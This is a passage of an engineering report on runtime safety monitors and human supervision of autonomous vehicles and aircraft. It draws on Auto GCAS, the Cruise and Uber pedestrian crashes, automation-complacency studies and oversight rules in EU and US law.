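Engineers must also decide when the primary controller regains control. If it regains control as soon as the danger has passed, the system can switch repeatedly between the two controllers, which wears out equipment and makes the ride unpleasant. A latched design keeps the fallback controller active until a stated condition is met, such as a human operator's approval.

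Hobbs, Mote and colleagues see it as an advantage that engineers can change the primary controller without verifying the safety mechanism again. But such a change can still affect the overall risk. Suppose the shuttle's fallback fails once in 1,000 activations. If the driving software needs it once every 10,000 km, the fallback fails once every 10 million km. If an update makes the software need it every 100 km, the fallback fails once every 100,000 km, although it is just as reliable per activation. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues accept that the primary controller must itself deserve some confidence. They also advise against runtime assurance where a simple controller would do the job, because every added component can fail.

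### When the shuttle must brake

The shuttle's monitor needs to know how much room the fallback requires:

stopping distance = speed × delay + speed² ÷ (2 × braking rate)

The shuttle's requirement allows 0.5 seconds between detecting a person and commanding the brakes. The braking rates here are illustrative:

| Road and speed | Braking rate | Distance during the delay | Distance while braking | Total |
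|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry, 10 m/s | 5 m/s² | 5 m | 10 m | 15 m |
| Slippery, 10 m/s | 2.5 m/s² | 5 m | 20 m | 25 m |
| Slippery, 8.8 m/s | 2.5 m/s² | 4.4 m | 15.5 m | 19.9 m |

The sensors detect a person at 20 m. On a dry road, the shuttle stops with 5 m to spare. On a slippery road, it needs another 20 m to stop after the delay but has only 15 m left, so it hits the person at 5 m/s (18 km/h).

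The collision is already unavoidable when the person appears, so the monitor has to enforce a lower speed beforehand, in this case about 8.8 m/s. The shuttle's operating domain allows 10 m/s in light rain, which is safe only if the brakes can slow it by at least 3.3 m/s² on a wet road.

The delay between checks and measurement errors reduce even the dry-road margin. If the monitor checks ten times a second, the shuttle can travel about 1 m between checks. If the measured speed is also 0.5 m/s too low and the measured distance 1 m too long, the shuttle needs 18.3 m. A person walking towards it at 1.5 m/s would raise the required distance to about 22 m, beyond the detection range. The team would have to lower the speed limit, improve the sensors or shorten the delay.

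### Filtering commands instead of switching

A Simplex monitor leaves the driving software alone until the last safe moment and then replaces it completely. A filter makes smaller corrections earlier. It usually relies on a control barrier function, written *h*, which measures the safety margin. The margin is positive in safe states and zero at their boundary. The filter accepts a command only if it satisfies the barrier condition:

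d*h*/d*t* + α(*h*) ≥ 0

Here d*h*/d*t* is the rate at which the margin changes, and α is a function that is zero when *h* is zero and rises with *h*. The margin may shrink, but the maximum allowed rate falls as the margin gets smaller and is zero when the margin is zero. Among the commands that meet this condition, the filter picks the one closest to the primary controller's command.

For the shuttle, *h* can be the spare distance from the braking proof, *d* − *v*²/(2*b*), where *d* is the distance to the person, *v* the speed and *b* the braking rate. If α(*h*) is simply *kh*, the barrier condition limits the shuttle's acceleration *a*:

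*a* ≤ *b*(*kh*/*v* − 1)

With *b* = 5 m/s², *k* = 1 per second, a speed of 10 m/s and no delay, the two designs behave like this:

| Distance to the person | Spare distance | Filter | Simplex switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 m | 10 m | Holds the speed at 10 m/s or less | Does nothing |
| 15 m | 5 m | Brakes at 2.5 m/s² or more | Does nothing |
| 12 m | 2 m | Brakes at 4 m/s² or more | Does nothing |
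| 10 m | 0 m | Brakes at 5 m/s² | Brakes at 5 m/s² |

Each row is a separate case in which the shuttle is still travelling at 10 m/s. In practice, a filtered shuttle would already have slowed before it came within 12 m. The engineers choose *k*. If they doubled it to 2, the shuttle could hold its speed until it was 15 m away, but it would then have to brake harder.

Filtering is gentler on passengers and can enforce several limits at once, but it needs more computation and a margin function that always leaves at least one acceptable command. Finding such a function is the main difficulty for a complex vehicle. A filter also needs access to low-level commands such as thrust or braking. Hobbs and colleagues note that a filter that can only change a spacecraft's waypoints tends to intervene more often than necessary.

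Switching is easier to explain and verify than filtering. The first ASTM standard for runtime assurance in uncrewed aircraft used the Simplex design, and a later edition also allowed filters. The shuttle could sensibly combine a filter for everyday corrections with a simple switch to braking as a backup.

### Automatic ground-collision avoidance

The most convincing operating record for runtime assurance comes from fighter aircraft with human pilots. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) takes over if a pilot is about to fly into the ground, for instance after passing out in a tight turn. DefenceTalk reports 34 such crashes of US Air Force F-16s between 1992 and 2004, with 24 deaths.

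Auto GCAS is a Simplex switch with the pilot as the primary controller. It uses satellite and inertial navigation to locate the aircraft on a digital terrain map. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the system builds a profile of the highest points ahead and continually calculates the path the aircraft would follow in a recovery. If that path would come within a buffer distance of the terrain, the system rolls the F-16 upright and pulls up at 5g. It returns control to the pilot once the aircraft will clear the ground.

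The developers ranked "do no harm" first, "do not interfere" second and "prevent collisions" third. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues say this order was critical to acceptance, though it seems odd for a safety system. One pilot predicted that a single false "fly-up" would probably make pilots switch the system off.

To set a limit on needless interventions by Auto GCAS, researchers in 1995 had pilots dive towards the ground and pull up when they no longer felt comfortable. The developers used the results to choose a limit of 1.5 seconds. An intervention that begins less than 1.5 seconds before a recovery would be too late does not count as a nuisance, because an alert pilot would already have pulled up. Pilots can also choose a mode with smaller buffers for low flying, interrupt a recovery, or turn the system off. The system does not act during landing or aerial refuelling, or when equipment it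 depends on has failed.

According to Air Combat Command, the test programme that ended in 2010 included 103 flights and 1,670 automatic fly-ups without a failure. By the 3/*n* rule, the failure rate per fly-up was below 0.18%, with 95% confidence, in conditions like those of the tests. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues give a reliability of 98%, which presumably measures something else.

F-16s began flying with Auto GCAS in late 2014. In May 2016, a student pilot lost consciousness in a turn at nearly 9g, and his aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. In its fourth save, the system recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground, while the pilot's instructor was still shouting at him to pull up.

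In an old post reproduced by Defence Blog, the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, said the system had by then saved 10 pilots and 9 F-16s. The total has probably risen since, but Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* says only that the system has saved "numerous pilots". The F-35 received the system in 2019, and Asia Times reported about a year later that it had not yet saved an F-35A.

The four early saves came in about 20 months, or 2.4 a year, which is close to the earlier rate of 2.6 F-16 crashes a year. The comparison is rough because not every F-16 had the system, the fleet had changed, and counting a save requires judging that the pilot would not have recovered in time.

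Auto GCAS has an easier task than the shuttle's monitor, because mountains do not move and engineers can map them in advance. The shuttle has to detect people with sensors that sometimes report a person who isn't there. Suppose the monitor makes ten checks a second and one check in a million produces such a false report. A shuttle that drives five hours a day makes 180,000 checks a day, so ten shuttles would brake needlessly about 1.8 times a day, or 657 times a year. If the monitor also prevented ten real collisions a year, more than 98% of its interventions would be unnecessary.

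The team could require two detections in a row, which would add a delay of 0.1 seconds, or 1 m of travel at full speed. This would eliminate almost all false detections only if they were independent. The real improvement would be smaller because a reflection in a shop window can last for several seconds. A hard stop can injure standing passengers, so the team has to weigh those injuries against the collisions that hard stops would prevent.

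### Monitoring the learned component

The monitors above check where the vehicle is heading. Another kind checks a neural network's internal values for signs that its next decisions may be poor. One such sign is an out-of-distribution input, meaning one unlike anything in the network's training data. For example, if an internal value that was usually between 1 and 3 during training suddenly reaches 9, the input may be out-of-distribution.

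Hobbs and colleagues tested a monitor called BetterNet on the network that pointed their small satellite. They ran the network in simulation and fitted a statistical model that relates its internal activity to the probability of meeting two requirements. The satellite had to point within 30° of the commanded direction and stay at least 45° away from the Sun. BetterNet also calculates an outlier score, which measures how much a situation differs from the simulated ones.

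The researchers then applied the watchdog to data from the real mission. The performance it predicted began to fall clearly at about 900 seconds. At about 1,250 seconds, the satellite stopped meeting the pointing requirement because it was turning to avoid the Sun. The watchdog gave almost six minutes' warning. The outlier score stayed low throughout, which means the situation was familiar but difficult. A monitor that checked only for unfamiliar inputs would not have raised an alarm.

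This result is promising, but it is a single case. It gives no false-alarm rate, and the length of the warning depends on how far the prediction must fall to trigger an alarm. The network was also behaving correctly, since avoiding the Sun mattered more than exact pointing, so switching to a fallback might not have helped. Because the Sun's position is predictable, a simple geometric calculation might have given the same warning. Hobbs and colleagues do not show the watchdog intervening, and they leave the performance of their separate safety guardrails to future work.

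Engineers could also monitor the confidence that a network reports in its own answers, but this check has limits. In *GURU*, Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues (2026) warn that a model can be confidently wrong in conditions it has never seen, because the gaps in what it has learned affect its confidence as well as its answers. They work for a company that sells an alternative, but their argument is sound. Zheng and colleagues recommend that a perception component report "unknown" when its assumptions no longer hold, so that other software doesn't rely on a guess. For the shuttle, a cautious rule would be to brake for any unknown object in its path as if it were a person.

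### When the fallback causes harm

A robotaxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, followed a similar rule in San Francisco on 2 October 2023, but its next action made matters worse. A human driver hit a pedestrian in the neighbouring lane, and the impact threw her in front of the robotaxi. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, reconstructs what followed from two reports that Cruise had commissioned:

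| Time from the robotaxi's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −0.78 s | The pedestrian enters the robotaxi's lane, 6.6 m ahead |
| −0.25 s | The robotaxi sends steering and braking commands |
| 0 s | It hits her at 30 km/h, and its software records a side impact |
| 0.23 s | Its left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 s | It stops |
| 1.83 s | It starts to pull over, with her underneath |
| 8.8 s | It stops for good, after dragging her about 6 m at up to 12 km/h |

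The robotaxi was pulling over to reach a minimal risk condition, the industry's term for a stable stop that should reduce the risk of a crash. Pulling over can be reasonable after a minor side impact, because a stationary car in traffic is a hazard. But the software had misidentified the collision and lost track of the pedestrian, so it chose a manoeuvre suited to a different kind of accident. Her legs were visible to a side camera throughout, but the software detected them only briefly and neither classified nor tracked them.

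The vehicle had still not detected the woman underneath it when a second check found that a wheel was slipping and triggered a gradual stop. Without that check, it might have dragged her up to 30 m.

Investigators found no hardware or software failure in the Cruise robotaxi that dragged a pedestrian, so a monitor that looked only for broken parts would not have detected a problem. Koopman argues that a vehicle should not move after a collision until it is clear where every vulnerable road user is, including under the vehicle. He suggests that criticism of stranded robotaxis may have encouraged Cruise to clear the road quickly. Moving made the pedestrian's severe injuries worse, while a minute's wait would have delayed some traffic. Remote staff connected within five seconds of the impact, but the robotaxi had already started moving again. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging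 Mishap* (2024) concludes that waiting for their confirmation could have prevented the dragging.

Half a second also mattered in the first impact. One of the reports found that the robotaxi would have avoided contact if it had braked as soon as the pedestrian entered the lane. It took 0.53 seconds to send the braking command, about the delay the shuttle's requirement allows, and covered about 4.4 of the 6.6 metres in that time.

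California suspended Cruise's permits three weeks later, and the company recalled 950 vehicles. Cruise's first reports to NHTSA had left out the dragging. According to FreightWaves' *Why Robotaxis Keep Failing While AV Trucks Take the Slow Road*, Cruise admitted in November 2024 to filing a false report and agreed to a $500,000 criminal fine. Koopman advises readers to assume that both commissioned reports present the company as favorably as possible, so the faults described in them are probably real but may not be the only ones.

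### Wrong estimates and shared faults

A monitor relies on data about the vehicle and its surroundings, which can be wrong. If Auto GCAS had the wrong attitude data for an F-16, it could roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground, so it checks its data sources and shuts itself off if one fails. That is reasonable with a pilot on board, but a driverless shuttle whose monitor shuts itself off has lost its protection and should stop.

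Common integrity checks include a regular "heartbeat" signal from each component and a test that every reading is plausible. Plausibility checks need care because they can reject correct data, as one did with HAKUTO-R's radar readings. Engineers can also design a filter that satisfies the barrier condition even for the worst value in a stated range, such as braking rates from 2.5 to 5 m/s². This protects against uncertainty within that range, but not against sensors failing to detect a person.

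The primary controller and the monitor can also fail for the same reason. Suppose a vehicle's primary controller and monitor each miss one person in 1,000. If their misses are independent, both miss the same person once in a million cases. If a shared cause, such as a dirty sensor that both use, accounts for a tenth of the primary controller's misses, both miss the same person about once in 10,000 cases, which is 100 times as often.

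A monitor that ran a copy of the driving software would share its faults, so the monitor needs a different design. Grosvenor and colleagues note that design diversity is the established defence against shared faults in the digital controls of nuclear plants. The shuttle's monitor could have its own radar and simple code that brakes for any solid object, without using the driving software's list of people and vehicles. The monitor and the driving software could still fail together, for example because of a wrong map or a hill that hides a person from every sensor.

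The monitor's code also needs checking. NASA uses a tool called Copilot to translate short descriptions of monitors into C programs. In *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)*, Scott, Perez and colleagues (2025) built a verifier that tries to prove that each program behaves exactly as its description requires. It found several bugs in Copilot, including unsafe use of memory and a function that returned 1 instead of 0 for an input of 0. The verifier took just under a year to build, but it can check many monitors. Its proofs cover only the translation. If engineers assume that a shuttle brakes at 5 m/s² when it manages only 2.5, a correctly translated monitor will still trigger braking too late.

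### When stopping is not safe

Braking works as a fallback for the shuttle because a stopped shuttle is usually safe. An aeroplane has to keep moving, so its fallback might be to circle in clear airspace. A spacecraft flying near another can enter an orbit that keeps the two apart without using fuel.

In a standard simplified model of two spacecraft in the same orbital plane, a visiting craft can coast around the other along an ellipse twice as long as it is wide. If the ellipse extends 600 m from its centre at its narrowest and 1,200 m at its longest, the visitor never comes within 500 m of the other craft. The visitor's monitor therefore has to check that it can still reach such an ellipse safely with its remaining fuel. Small disturbances would gradually change the path, so the visitor would need occasional corrections. The last metres before docking need different limits, because the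 two craft are then supposed to touch.

The fallback can store the latest escape path that passed the monitor's check and follow it if the next search fails. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues point out that even an unverified program, such as a neural network, can then propose escape paths, provided that a trusted check accepts or rejects each one. The stored path remains safe only while its assumptions hold, so another aircraft entering the planned circle can make the path useless.

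Fallbacks can also conflict with each other. An aircraft that is about to hit the ground may also be close to a boundary it must not cross. One experimental design deals with the most urgent danger first, as a pilot would, so it may cross the boundary while avoiding the ground. A combined system can look for a manoeuvre that avoids both, but it costs much more and takes longer to develop.

A lander in its final descent cannot stop or circle, so its fallback controller has to land it another way, perhaps with fewer sensors or a less precise position estimate. Engineers have to verify the fallback as thoroughly as the main controller, because the lander has no other option if the fallback fails.

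## Dividing decisions between people and the system

Engineers often assign a decision to a human supervisor when they trust neither the main controller nor its fallback to make it. This works only if the supervisor has enough time, can see what matters and can still change the outcome. Engineers therefore have to set requirements for the supervisor's role and test it, as they would for a sensor or a brake.

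### Allocating each function

*On the Practices of Autonomous Systems Development* (Goseva-Popstojanova, Hood and colleagues, 2025) describes a framework by the psychologist Raja Parasuraman and colleagues that separates four functions: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A team can assign each function separately, so that software watches for ice, for example, while a person decides whether to cancel the service.

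For each function, the team estimates how long a person or program would have between the first sign of a problem and the last moment at which action still helps. It also asks who has the better information, how bad a wrong action would be compared with doing nothing, and who could reverse the action. For the shuttle's emergency braking, the first estimate is:

time available = (detection distance − braking distance) ÷ speed = (20 m − 10 m) ÷ 10 m/s = 1 second

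The software needs half a second to respond. A person who has to look up, understand the scene and reach for a control would usually need more than one second, so the software has to brake by itself.

Suppose an attendant rides in the shuttle for its first few months. The team might divide some decisions like this, with illustrative times:

| Decision | Time available | Better informed | Reversible? | Arrangement |
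|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake for a person ahead | 1 second | Software | Partly, but a hard stop can injure standing passengers | No human role |
| Steer round a parked lorry | 10 seconds | Both | Yes, until the shuttle meets oncoming traffic | Monitoring with a veto |
| Drive through roadworks missing from the map | 30 seconds, if the city reports them in advance | Attendant | Yes, by stopping | Takeover on request |
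| Move off after a collision | Minutes | Attendant, who can look underneath | No, if someone is trapped | Prior approval |

These arrangements differ mainly in what happens if the attendant does nothing. The shuttle stays where it is under prior approval, goes ahead under a veto, and needs an automatic fallback after an unanswered takeover request. Prior approval is therefore the safest choice when waiting is safe and a mistake would be permanent, and a veto suits frequent decisions that someone can easily undo.

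Prior approval also has a drawback, because a person who approves hundreds of good proposals may stop examining them. The workshop report by Farrell and colleagues describes DAISY, a prototype for hospital emergency departments that suggests diagnoses and tests but leaves the final judgement to a clinician. Its designers used rules that clinicians specified, so that a clinician could examine the reasoning behind a suggestion.

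Adding a person to an AI system doesn't always improve decisions. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with an AI system performed 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone. If the software is more accurate than its supervisor, the supervisor may overrule it when it is right.

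### What levels of automation add

The engineer Thomas Sheridan introduced levels of automation in the 1970s, and Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens later applied a ten-point scale to each of the four functions. The scale runs from level 1, where a person does everything, to level 10, where the computer decides everything. The most useful distinction is between level 5, where the computer acts only if a person approves, and level 6, where it acts unless a person objects in time. Two designs with the same screen and buttons can differ in this one respect.

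A team also learns more from rating each function separately than from a single label such as "semi-autonomous". The shuttle could be rated high for sensing and low for deciding whether to move off after a collision.

The levels describe who is supposed to decide, but they don't show whether that person is able to. A system that gives someone half a second to veto an action and one that gives them ten minutes are both level 6. A higher level isn't necessarily better or safer, and the steps between levels aren't equal. Some scales also measure more than one thing. One six-level scale for spacecraft, which Goseva-Popstojanova and colleagues summarise, has separate levels for reasoning on the ground and on board, although moving a computer doesn't by itself change how much control people have.

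The levels for road vehicles, from 0 to 5, can also give a misleading idea of how hard the driver's job is. At Level 2 the driver must watch the road constantly, and at Level 3 the driver must be ready to take over. A driver who rarely has to act may find it harder to act well, even though a higher level appears to leave less to do.

### Why people monitor reliable automation badly

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper on industrial process control, Lisanne Bainbridge described how designers automate a job because they consider people unreliable, then leave people the tasks that the designers could not automate. The operator has to watch for rare failures, which people do badly, and then take control in an unusual situation with skills that have faded from lack of use. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automation, which seldom needs an operator to intervene, may require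 the greatest investment in training.

Watching for rare events is tiring even without automation. In the 1940s, Norman Mackworth asked observers to watch a clock hand for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed about 16% of these in the first half-hour and about 26% in the second.

People are tempted to rely on automation. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) gave volunteers a simulated flight task in which they steered and managed fuel while a program watched for faults in the engine gauges. The volunteers had to catch any faults the program missed. They caught about 33% of these when the program's reliability stayed constant, compared with about 82% when it alternated between high and low. Volunteers who had only the gauges to watch caught nearly all the missed faults, so divided attention was an important part of the problem.

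The US National Transportation Safety Board's accident report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reviews this research and finds similar lapses in air traffic control, aviation and shipping. It concludes that people are worse at detecting failures when failures are rare. Improving the software can therefore weaken the supervision that a team relies on to catch the remaining faults.

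A person supervising an automated system can be looking at a hazard and still fail to intervene in time. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), Victor and colleagues had drivers supervise a highly reliable self-steering car on a test track for about half an hour. The car then failed to avoid an obstacle, and 28% of the drivers hit it even though they were looking at it. Reminders had kept their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, but some drivers apparently expected the car to avoid the obstacle.

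*Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, 2014) combined the results of 18 experiments. More automation improved routine performance and reduced workload, but people knew less about the situation and coped worse when the automation failed. The harm was greatest when automation chose actions as well as analysing information. This supports assigning the four functions separately, since a team can automate the analysis and still have a person choose the action.

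There is also evidence of lost skill in medicine. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) examined four Polish centres that had introduced software for spotting growths in the bowel. In examinations without the software, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before its introduction and in 22.4% afterwards. The 95% confidence interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. The study was observational, so changes in the patients or the doctors' workload could explain part of the drop.

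Drivers also need time to resume control. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) analysed 129 studies and found a mean takeover time of 2.7 seconds, with averages for individual conditions ranging from 0.7 to almost 20 seconds. Drivers took longer if they were holding a device or looking away from the road, and less time if the situation was urgent. A designer shouldn't plan around the mean, because many drivers are slower. If the shuttle's team allowed ten seconds for a takeover, the software would have to detect a problem 100 m ahead at top speed, which is five times the distance at which it can detect a person.

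### The death in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, a test vehicle belonging to Uber killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. It was a modified Volvo with software that did all the driving on mapped routes. An operator sat behind the wheel to watch the road and take over in an emergency, and Uber's procedures required her to keep her hands and foot hovering over the controls. The vehicle had driven itself for about 19 minutes. According to the NTSB, the last six seconds went like this:

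| Time before impact | Driving software | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 s | Has not yet detected the pedestrian | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 s | Radar detects the pedestrian, and the software classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 s | Reclassifies her as an unknown object that is not moving | Looking down |
| 4.2–2.7 s | Switches between "vehicle" and "unknown", and predicts that she will stay still or move along the next lane | Looking down |
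| 2.6 s | Reclassifies her as a bicycle, still outside the vehicle's path | Looking down |
| 1.5 s | Reclassifies her as unknown, partly in its lane, and plans to steer round her | Looking down |
| 1.2 s | Reclassifies her as a bicycle in its path, finds that it can no longer steer round her, and suppresses braking | Looking down |
| About 1 s | Still suppressing braking | Looks up |
| 0.2 s | Sounds an alert and plans to slow down gradually | Looking ahead |
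| 0.02 s | Disengages as the operator steers | Starts to steer left |
| 0 s | | The vehicle hits the pedestrian at 39 mph |

The operator braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

The sensors detected the pedestrian in time, but the software could not predict her path. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object. It also did not account for pedestrians trying to cross away from a crosswalk. Uber's fleet had driven the route about 50,000 times, and operators said they routinely encountered people crossing that way.

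Uber had added the one-second pause in braking because it feared false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. During the pause, the software was supposed to check the hazard while the operator took control, but it did not alert her when the pause began. If the permitted braking could no longer prevent a crash after the pause, the software would not brake hard to reduce the damage.

Removing the pause alone would have helped only a little, because Uber had also limited how quickly braking could build up. A calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that the vehicle would still have hit her at about 35 mph if it had braked as hard as Uber allowed, starting 1.2 seconds before impact. With the faster build-up that Uber permitted after the crash, the speed would have been about 23 mph.

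#### Available and needed time

The vehicle came out of a bend 3.9 seconds before impact, and from then on an attentive driver would normally have been looking towards the pedestrian. She was 243 feet (74 m) away and the vehicle was travelling at about 20 m/s. Tests showed that it could brake at 9 m/s² on that road:

braking distance = 20² ÷ (2 × 9) ≈ 22 m

time available = (74 − 22) ÷ 20 = 2.6 seconds

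The NTSB gives a stricter figure of 1.9 seconds. It appears to have subtracted the whole stopping time from the time to impact, although braking would have delayed the impact. On either figure, a driver who braked fully after 1.5 seconds would have stopped in time. A driver who took 2.7 seconds, the mean in the takeover experiments, would have been slightly too late.

When the operator looked up, the vehicle was about 18 m from the pedestrian and needed 20 m to stop, so braking could not have prevented the collision even if the operator had reacted instantly.

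#### Missing safeguards

The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down for 34% of the time the vehicle was moving on public roads. In the last three minutes she looked down 23 times. Earlier in the trip, on the same stretch of road, she looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break.

Uber could have discovered this behaviour, because a camera recorded the operator. But supervisors rarely checked the recordings, and usually only after someone had reported a possible violation. Even so, they had caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule in less than a year. About five months before the crash, Uber had also removed the second operator from its vehicles. It had simplified event recording so that one person could do it, but this left nobody else in the vehicle to notice that the driver was not watching.

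Volvo's emergency braking system could have acted without the operator. Uber had switched it off during automated driving because the two systems' radars could interfere and the brakes could not prioritise conflicting commands. In Volvo's simulations, its system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulations assumed perfect sensors, so they probably overstate the benefit. Still, Uber relied on a person to respond within seconds when the car already had an automatic system for that task.

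After the crash, Uber restored the second operator, kept Volvo's braking active and installed a camera that alerts both the operator and a supervisor if the operator looks away for several seconds.

### How to test supervision

A team has to test supervisors under their actual working conditions. The Tempe operator had completed three weeks of training and driven the route 73 times in automated mode. A ten-minute demonstration with motivated engineers would have revealed little about her attention in the middle of an evening shift. Test participants should have the same training, shift length and other duties as the people who will do the job, and enough experience with the system to be used to it working well.

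Attendants should not know when a failure will occur, or expect one in every test session. If the software fails every ten minutes in the test but once a month in service, attendants will be more alert in the test than in service. On a closed track, the shuttle's team could let attendants complete a week of normal trips, then have the software ignore a dummy that moves into the road. An independent safety system should stop the vehicle if the attendant does not.

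Only the first such failure is a complete surprise, so each attendant provides one fully valid result. If 36 of 40 attendants intervene in time, the success rate is 90%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 76% to 97%. By the 3/*n* rule, the team would need to test about 300 attendants with no misses to show that attendants miss fewer than 1% of failures. Few projects can test that many, which is a good reason to avoid designs that depend on near-perfect supervision.

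The team should record how long each attendant takes to look at the hazard, touch a control and make the vehicle respond. It should also measure the quality of the response, such as how close the vehicle came to the dummy and whether it swerved into another lane. A fast takeover does not always prevent an accident, since an attendant could grab the wheel after one second and steer into oncoming traffic.

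Workload needs a lower limit as well as an upper one, since a person with almost nothing to do may stop paying attention. Questionnaires such as NASA's Task Load Index ask people to rate their mental effort, time pressure and frustration. They are inexpensive, but people fill them in afterwards and may not remember a lapse. Eye tracking and responses to occasional signals can detect some of the lapses they miss.

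Operators' trust is well calibrated if they rely on the system when it is right and intervene when it is wrong. Suppose the system gives 100 recommendations and 95 are correct. An operator who accepts all of them makes the right choice 95% of the time but catches none of the five errors. The validation team should therefore report both the share of correct recommendations that operators accept and the share of wrong ones they reject.

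### What the law asks for

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse its decisions, and stop it safely. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Under Article 26, organisations that use such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

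These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The later date applies to AI in products, such as lifts, that already need safety approval under certain EU laws. Road vehicles and aircraft have their own approval rules, which lawmakers must adapt to take account of requirements like Article 14, so the article would not apply directly to the shuttle. The Act excludes systems used only for military purposes.

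The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09) took effect on 25 January 2023. The department summarises its central requirement as allowing commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The weapon must also have performed adequately under realistic conditions.

The Congressional Research Service (2026) explains that the directive's categories depend mainly on the operator's role in selecting targets. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) quotes the definition of a semi-autonomous weapon, which engages only targets or groups of targets that an operator has selected. An autonomous weapon can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. With some exceptions, senior officials must approve autonomous weapons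 before formal development, but the directive does not require a person to approve every target.

Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023) criticises the directive for allowing waivers of some senior reviews and leaving key terms ambiguous. The term "appropriate" does leave much to judgement. A fixed rule would be easier to check, but it could require a person's approval when a missile is seconds from hitting a ship.

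The directive may soon change. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update within 90 days and annual reviews afterwards. The update was still pending in July, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*. The 90 days ended on 3 September, so developers need to check whether a new version has replaced the 2023 text.

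Congress could also put the central phrase into law. The Senate Armed Services Committee included the phrase in the draft 2027 defence bill it finished in June 2026, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

Neither Article 14 nor the directive specifies what share of failures a supervisor must catch. A team could provide a stop button, train the operator and satisfy much of the wording without knowing whether the operator would press the button in time.

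### Safeguard or scapegoat?

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", because they absorb the blame for a system they had little control over, as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2022) examined 41 policies and argued that they assign people a task most cannot perform and make faulty software look acceptable.

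The outcome in Tempe partly fits this description. Prosecutors found no basis in 2019 for criminal charges against Uber, while the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. The NTSB, which does not assign legal blame, named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause. But it also listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors. It called her distraction a typical effect of automation complacency.

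However, the operator broke a clear rule, and an attentive driver would probably have had time to stop. Human supervisors can prevent accidents, and it would be a mistake to remove them from an immature system because some are inattentive. Uber's earlier record is consistent with supervisors having a real benefit. In the 18 months before the crash, the company recorded 37 crashes and incidents in automated mode, and the test vehicle struck something in only two of them. In one of those two, the operator had swerved into a parked car to avoid an oncoming vehicle. These figures don't measure how many crashes operators prevented, because that would require reconstructing what the software would have done each time an operator took over.

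An operator can be at fault for looking away, and the company can also be at fault for relying on operators never to do so. Uber could not know which operator would be distracted on a particular night, but its disciplinary records showed that some would be.

A team that counts supervision as a safeguard should therefore claim only the benefit it has measured. If the shuttle's attendants catch 80% of unannounced failures in time, and do not cause new accidents by intervening when the software is right, the team can claim that supervision prevents 80% of the accidents those failures would otherwise cause. It still has to make the remaining 20% acceptable by other means.

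## Supervising remotely and supervising many systems

Once the shuttle runs without an attendant, its supervisors sit in a control room and look after several shuttles at once. They see only what the shuttles transmit, their instructions arrive after a delay, and two shuttles may need help at the same time.

### Driving, assisting and setting goals

In remote driving, an operator steers and brakes from a distance while watching live video. In remote assistance, the operator answers questions or suggests actions, but the system controls its own motion. In goal-setting, the operator states what to achieve and the system works out how.

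Delay is most harmful in remote driving, because the driver reacts to an old picture and the command then takes time to arrive:

stopping distance = speed × (video delay + reaction time + command delay) + speed² ÷ (2 × braking rate)

Suppose each signal takes 0.25 seconds, the remote driver reacts in 1.5 seconds, and the shuttle brakes at 5 m/s². At 10 m/s the shuttle travels 20 m before it starts braking and another 10 m before it stops. The total of 30 m is 10 m more than its detection range. At 4.5 m/s (10 mph) it needs only 11 m. Remote driving is therefore an option for creeping out of an ambulance's way, but not for normal service. Even then, the shuttle must stop by itself if the connection fails.

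Remote assistance can tolerate longer delays if the vehicle is safe while it waits and checks the remote assistant's answer against its current surroundings. A shuttle behind a fallen branch can wait ten seconds for permission to go round it. If a cyclist arrives in the meantime, the shuttle has to let the cyclist pass first, even if the assistant has approved the manoeuvre.

Mars is about 225 million km from Earth on average, according to JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026). A radio signal takes about 12.5 minutes to travel that far.

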